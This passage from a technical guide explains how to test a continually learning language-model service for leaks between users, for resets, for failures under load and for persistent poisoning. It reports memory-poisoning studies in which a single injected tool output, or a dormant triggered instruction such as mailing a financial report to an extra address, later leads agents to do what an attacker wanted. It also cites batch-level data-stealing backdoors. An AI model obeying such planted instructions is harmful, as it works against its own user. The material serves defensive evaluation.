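4. Restore it again and run B's requests while A submits the marker and the system learns it.

After every write, the evaluator hashes B's fast weights, adapter, momentum and buffers, and separately hashes the shared weights. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. The test passes if all the hashes match across the three runs. The evaluator then compares the outputs, which can reveal a leak through something the hashes didn't cover.

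The evaluator should replay a recorded conversation as B's requests, including the model's answers. If the model writes new answers in each run, one different word changes the text that B's copy learns from, and every later hash will differ. With a recording, the evaluator can compare the probabilities the model gives to the same words across runs.

Rounding is the most likely cause of a false alarm, because it can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A GPU may group its additions differently when more requests share a batch, so A's presence can change the last digits of B's results even if none of A's data reaches B.

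Those last digits can change whole sentences. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking a model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable next token. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, and then the model wrote that he was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other 8. With kernels (small GPU programs) that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

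Rounding can also change the hashes, because the model computes B's writes from the same signals. Some writes vary even when the batch stays the same. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of the backward pass of FlashAttention, a common method for computing attention, where the order of additions can depend on which processor core finishes first. Training an adapter usually involves a backward pass through attention, so the evaluator needs a fixed-order version of that step too.

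Fixed-order kernels are slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, a popular serving program. This slowdown is acceptable in a test, but many providers won't accept it in production, so the evaluator should also test the production kernels and allow for the variation measured in step 3.

It is also worth checking that the kernels are independent of the batch. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, tested this by running one request in a baseline batch, repeating it in larger batches, and comparing the results bit by bit. Of the 83 published kernels they examined, all written by AI agents for batched work, 19 failed.

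Small differences in user B's results can come from user A's data rather than from harmless rounding. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialized parts of the network, the choice of parts can depend on what other sequences are being processed at the same time. To separate this from the effect of batch size, the evaluator can replace A's marker with filler text of the same length, sent at the same moments. If B's results depend on which text A sent, A's data is probably affecting them.

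*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov et al., 2025) presents a checker that can find where one user's output depends on another user's input, without running any requests. It labels each user's input and follows the labels through every operation in the model. If any part of one user's output carries another user's label, the model fails the check.

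Of 1,680 model files, the checker proved 361 safe, found leaks in 269, and did neither for the rest. The leaks came from an operation that compresses numbers to 8 bits using the smallest and largest values in the entire batch, so one user's extreme value changes the precision of everyone else's numbers. This breaks isolation, though an attacker might find it hard to exploit.

Each proof covers only one set of input sizes and assumes that the software around the model gives every user the right saved state. Many of the likely faults in a fast-weight service would occur in that software. A proof is therefore a useful addition to the twin-run test but can't replace it.

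A test that compares only outputs can miss a leak if users share something that affects only speed. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) sent a prompt from one account, then timed the response to a prompt with the same opening from another. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for random prompts, collecting both kinds in random order. In autumn 2024, 7 of the 17 providers they audited shared a cache among all users, so a fast response could show that somebody else had recently sent similar text. Comparing answers would not have revealed the sharing, because reusing a cache in this way doesn't change them. The evaluator should repeat this timing test on the fast-weight service, where a shared cache could also contain values computed with another user's weights.

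### The reset test

To test a reset, the evaluator teaches the model a marker, the name of a fern, in two identical accounts and resets only one. The model should still recall the name in the other account. If it can't recall the name in either, the marker may have faded on its own, and the test doesn't show whether the reset worked.

The evaluator then compares the data stored for the reset account with the data stored for a new one, including the fast weights, adapter, momentum, buffers, caches, checkpoints and queue of training examples. The test passes if the data match exactly, apart from labels such as the account number and creation date. The evaluator should then run the same new session on both accounts and compare them again, because leftover momentum changes the weights only at the next write. A final comparison after a server restart and a scheduled training job can catch an old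 checkpoint or training example that the reset missed.

An isolation test is likely to miss a leak if the planted marker appears only in certain situations. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes instructions that stay inactive until a particular task comes up, such as an instruction to send a copy of the monthly financial report to an extra address. An evaluator should plant a harmless marker that has a similar trigger and test for it both with and without the trigger.

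Random variation in answers can also cause false alarms, which probably explains the failures in the deletion check by Schneider and colleagues. If the fern's name reappears, the evaluator should check whether the model got it from an old document.

### The fault test

A boundary between users that works on a quiet server can fail when something goes wrong on a busy one. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a 2023 case in which, if a user canceled a request at the wrong moment, data could remain in a server connection and go to the next person who used it. That person usually got an error, but sometimes the leftover data matched the expected type and looked valid. The problem surfaced after a change to the server caused a surge in cancellations.

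The evaluator should run several hundred accounts, each with its own marker, and keep more sessions open than fit in GPU memory, so the server has to keep moving users' weights in and out of storage. The evaluator should force faults while this is happening.

| Fault to force | Required result |
|---|---|
| A write fails halfway | Its owner stays on the previous version |
| A's write arrives with B's identifier | The server checks it against A's login and rejects it |
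| The server crashes just before it commits a write | After the restart, the owner has a complete old version or a complete new one |
| A's weights roll back while B's are updating | A returns to the saved version and B's update finishes normally |
| A user cancels at each stage of a request | No later request receives the leftover data |

The test passes if every row gives the required result, no marker appears in the wrong account, and no account's hash changes without a write by its owner. Unexplained errors need investigation even if no marker leaks, since most of the misdirected data in the ChatGPT incident showed up as errors.

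If a test passes falsely, the reason is probably that the intended fault never happened. A crash one millisecond too late tests nothing, so testers have to confirm from the server's logs that each fault occurred at the intended point. The number of machines also matters. RW-TTT handled its five injected faults, but Yang and colleagues haven't tested it across several machines. A false alarm can occur if a fault changes which requests share a batch and rounding alters B's wording, so markers and hashes are better evidence than differences in text.

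### The containment test

A system could pass all three tests and still let one poisoned invoice mislead Rosa for a year. The containment test measures how strongly a marker affects its own user and how long the effect lasts.

The best template for this test is *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for poisoning of text memory. It follows agents through 155 sequences of sessions that involve office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. In most tests, the poison appears once, at the end of a tool's output in the first session, and the agent then carries on with ordinary tasks. Each new session starts with a fresh context, so the poison can affect later sessions only through the agent's memory.

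The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. Another model had refined the wording of the poison for each system.

| Memory system | Poison stored | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
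| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Graphiti stored the poison every time, but the agent acted on it in only 9% of later tasks, so counting successful writes would have greatly overstated the damage. Before the refinement, the five systems ranged from 8% to 21%. An evaluator who tries only one wording could therefore underestimate the risk.

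An evaluator should test both new and long-used accounts, because an account's history also affects the results. In longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, poison in Letta still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, while its effect in the other systems declined. But when about 50 harmless conversations came before those sequences, the poison in Letta affected no later tasks.

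*MemPoison* explicitly excludes poisoning of weights, and *MemoryDojo* tests only text memories. The multi-session design would work for weights, but several measurements have to change:

- *MemoryDojo* uses a language model to look for the poison among the stored notes. Nobody can read a weight matrix this way, so the evaluator has to save the weights before and after the write and compare how the two versions answer.
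- There is no retrieval to count, because a private adapter affects every request. The evaluator can measure the strength of the marker instead.
- Saved notes and old files have to be absent during the measurements, or the marker could come from text instead of weights.
- Gao and colleagues remove a suspicious note and repeat the request to see whether that note caused the bad answer. For weights, the equivalent is a twin account that goes through the same sessions without ever receiving the marker.

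A simple measure of strength is

strength = (probability of the marker answer in the marked copy) / (probability of the same answer in its twin)

If the marked copy gives the fern's name with 20% probability and the twin gives it with 0.1% probability, the strength is 200. A strength near 1 means the marker no longer has a measurable effect. The evaluator should repeat the measurement after each session and report both probabilities along with the strength, because an answer can become 200 times more likely and still be very rare.

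This test has no natural pass mark, so the operator should choose one before running it, such as a probability below 1% after ten sessions. A false pass is likely if the marker is harder to learn than a real attack, which is another reason to test a habit as well as a fact.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose the evaluator runs n independent trials and finds no leak. If the true chance of a leak per trial is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

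(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean trials, p could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a service with five million sessions a day would have 50,000 leaks a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need three million clean trials.

A more realistic fault might affect one session in 100,000. The service would then have about 50 leaks a day, but 300 trials would have only a 0.3% chance of finding one.

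Even these figures hold only if the trials resemble real use. If a fault occurs only when a request is cancelled under heavy load, running the same request 300 times on an idle server doesn't count as 300 independent trials. Attackers also won't choose requests at random. Tschantz and colleagues prove that no method can detect every flow of information in a system the analyst can't see inside, so outside testing can't prove that isolation holds.

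Checks on parameters and code are stronger because each one covers far more cases. Asking about a fern tests one question, while a matching hash shows that the weights are identical, which covers every question anyone could ask. A code review can cover sessions that nobody has run. The evaluator can also try to change the shared weights from the program that handles users' requests. If the operating system blocks the attempt, no user can change the weights by that route.

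Some checks can keep running after the evaluation. For example, the service could sign each private file together with its version number and its owner's identifier, then verify the signature every time it loads the file. This would catch swapped files in millions of real sessions, although it wouldn't help if the login identified the wrong person.

### Evidence to demand

| Claim | Evidence to demand | Not enough alone |
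|---|---|---|
| Other users' writes can't reach mine | Matching hashes in twin runs, and a review of the code that selects each user's weights | Similar answers or good benchmark scores |
| A reset removes everything | A list of everything that carries a write, with contents that match a new account's | The marker no longer appears |
| The boundary survives failures | Logs that show each fault happening under load, with no marker in the wrong account | Tests on an idle server |
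| Poison does limited harm to its own user | The marker's strength over time, in new and long-used accounts | Proof that users are isolated |
| Leaks are rare | The number of independent trials and the 3/n bound | "We found no leaks" |
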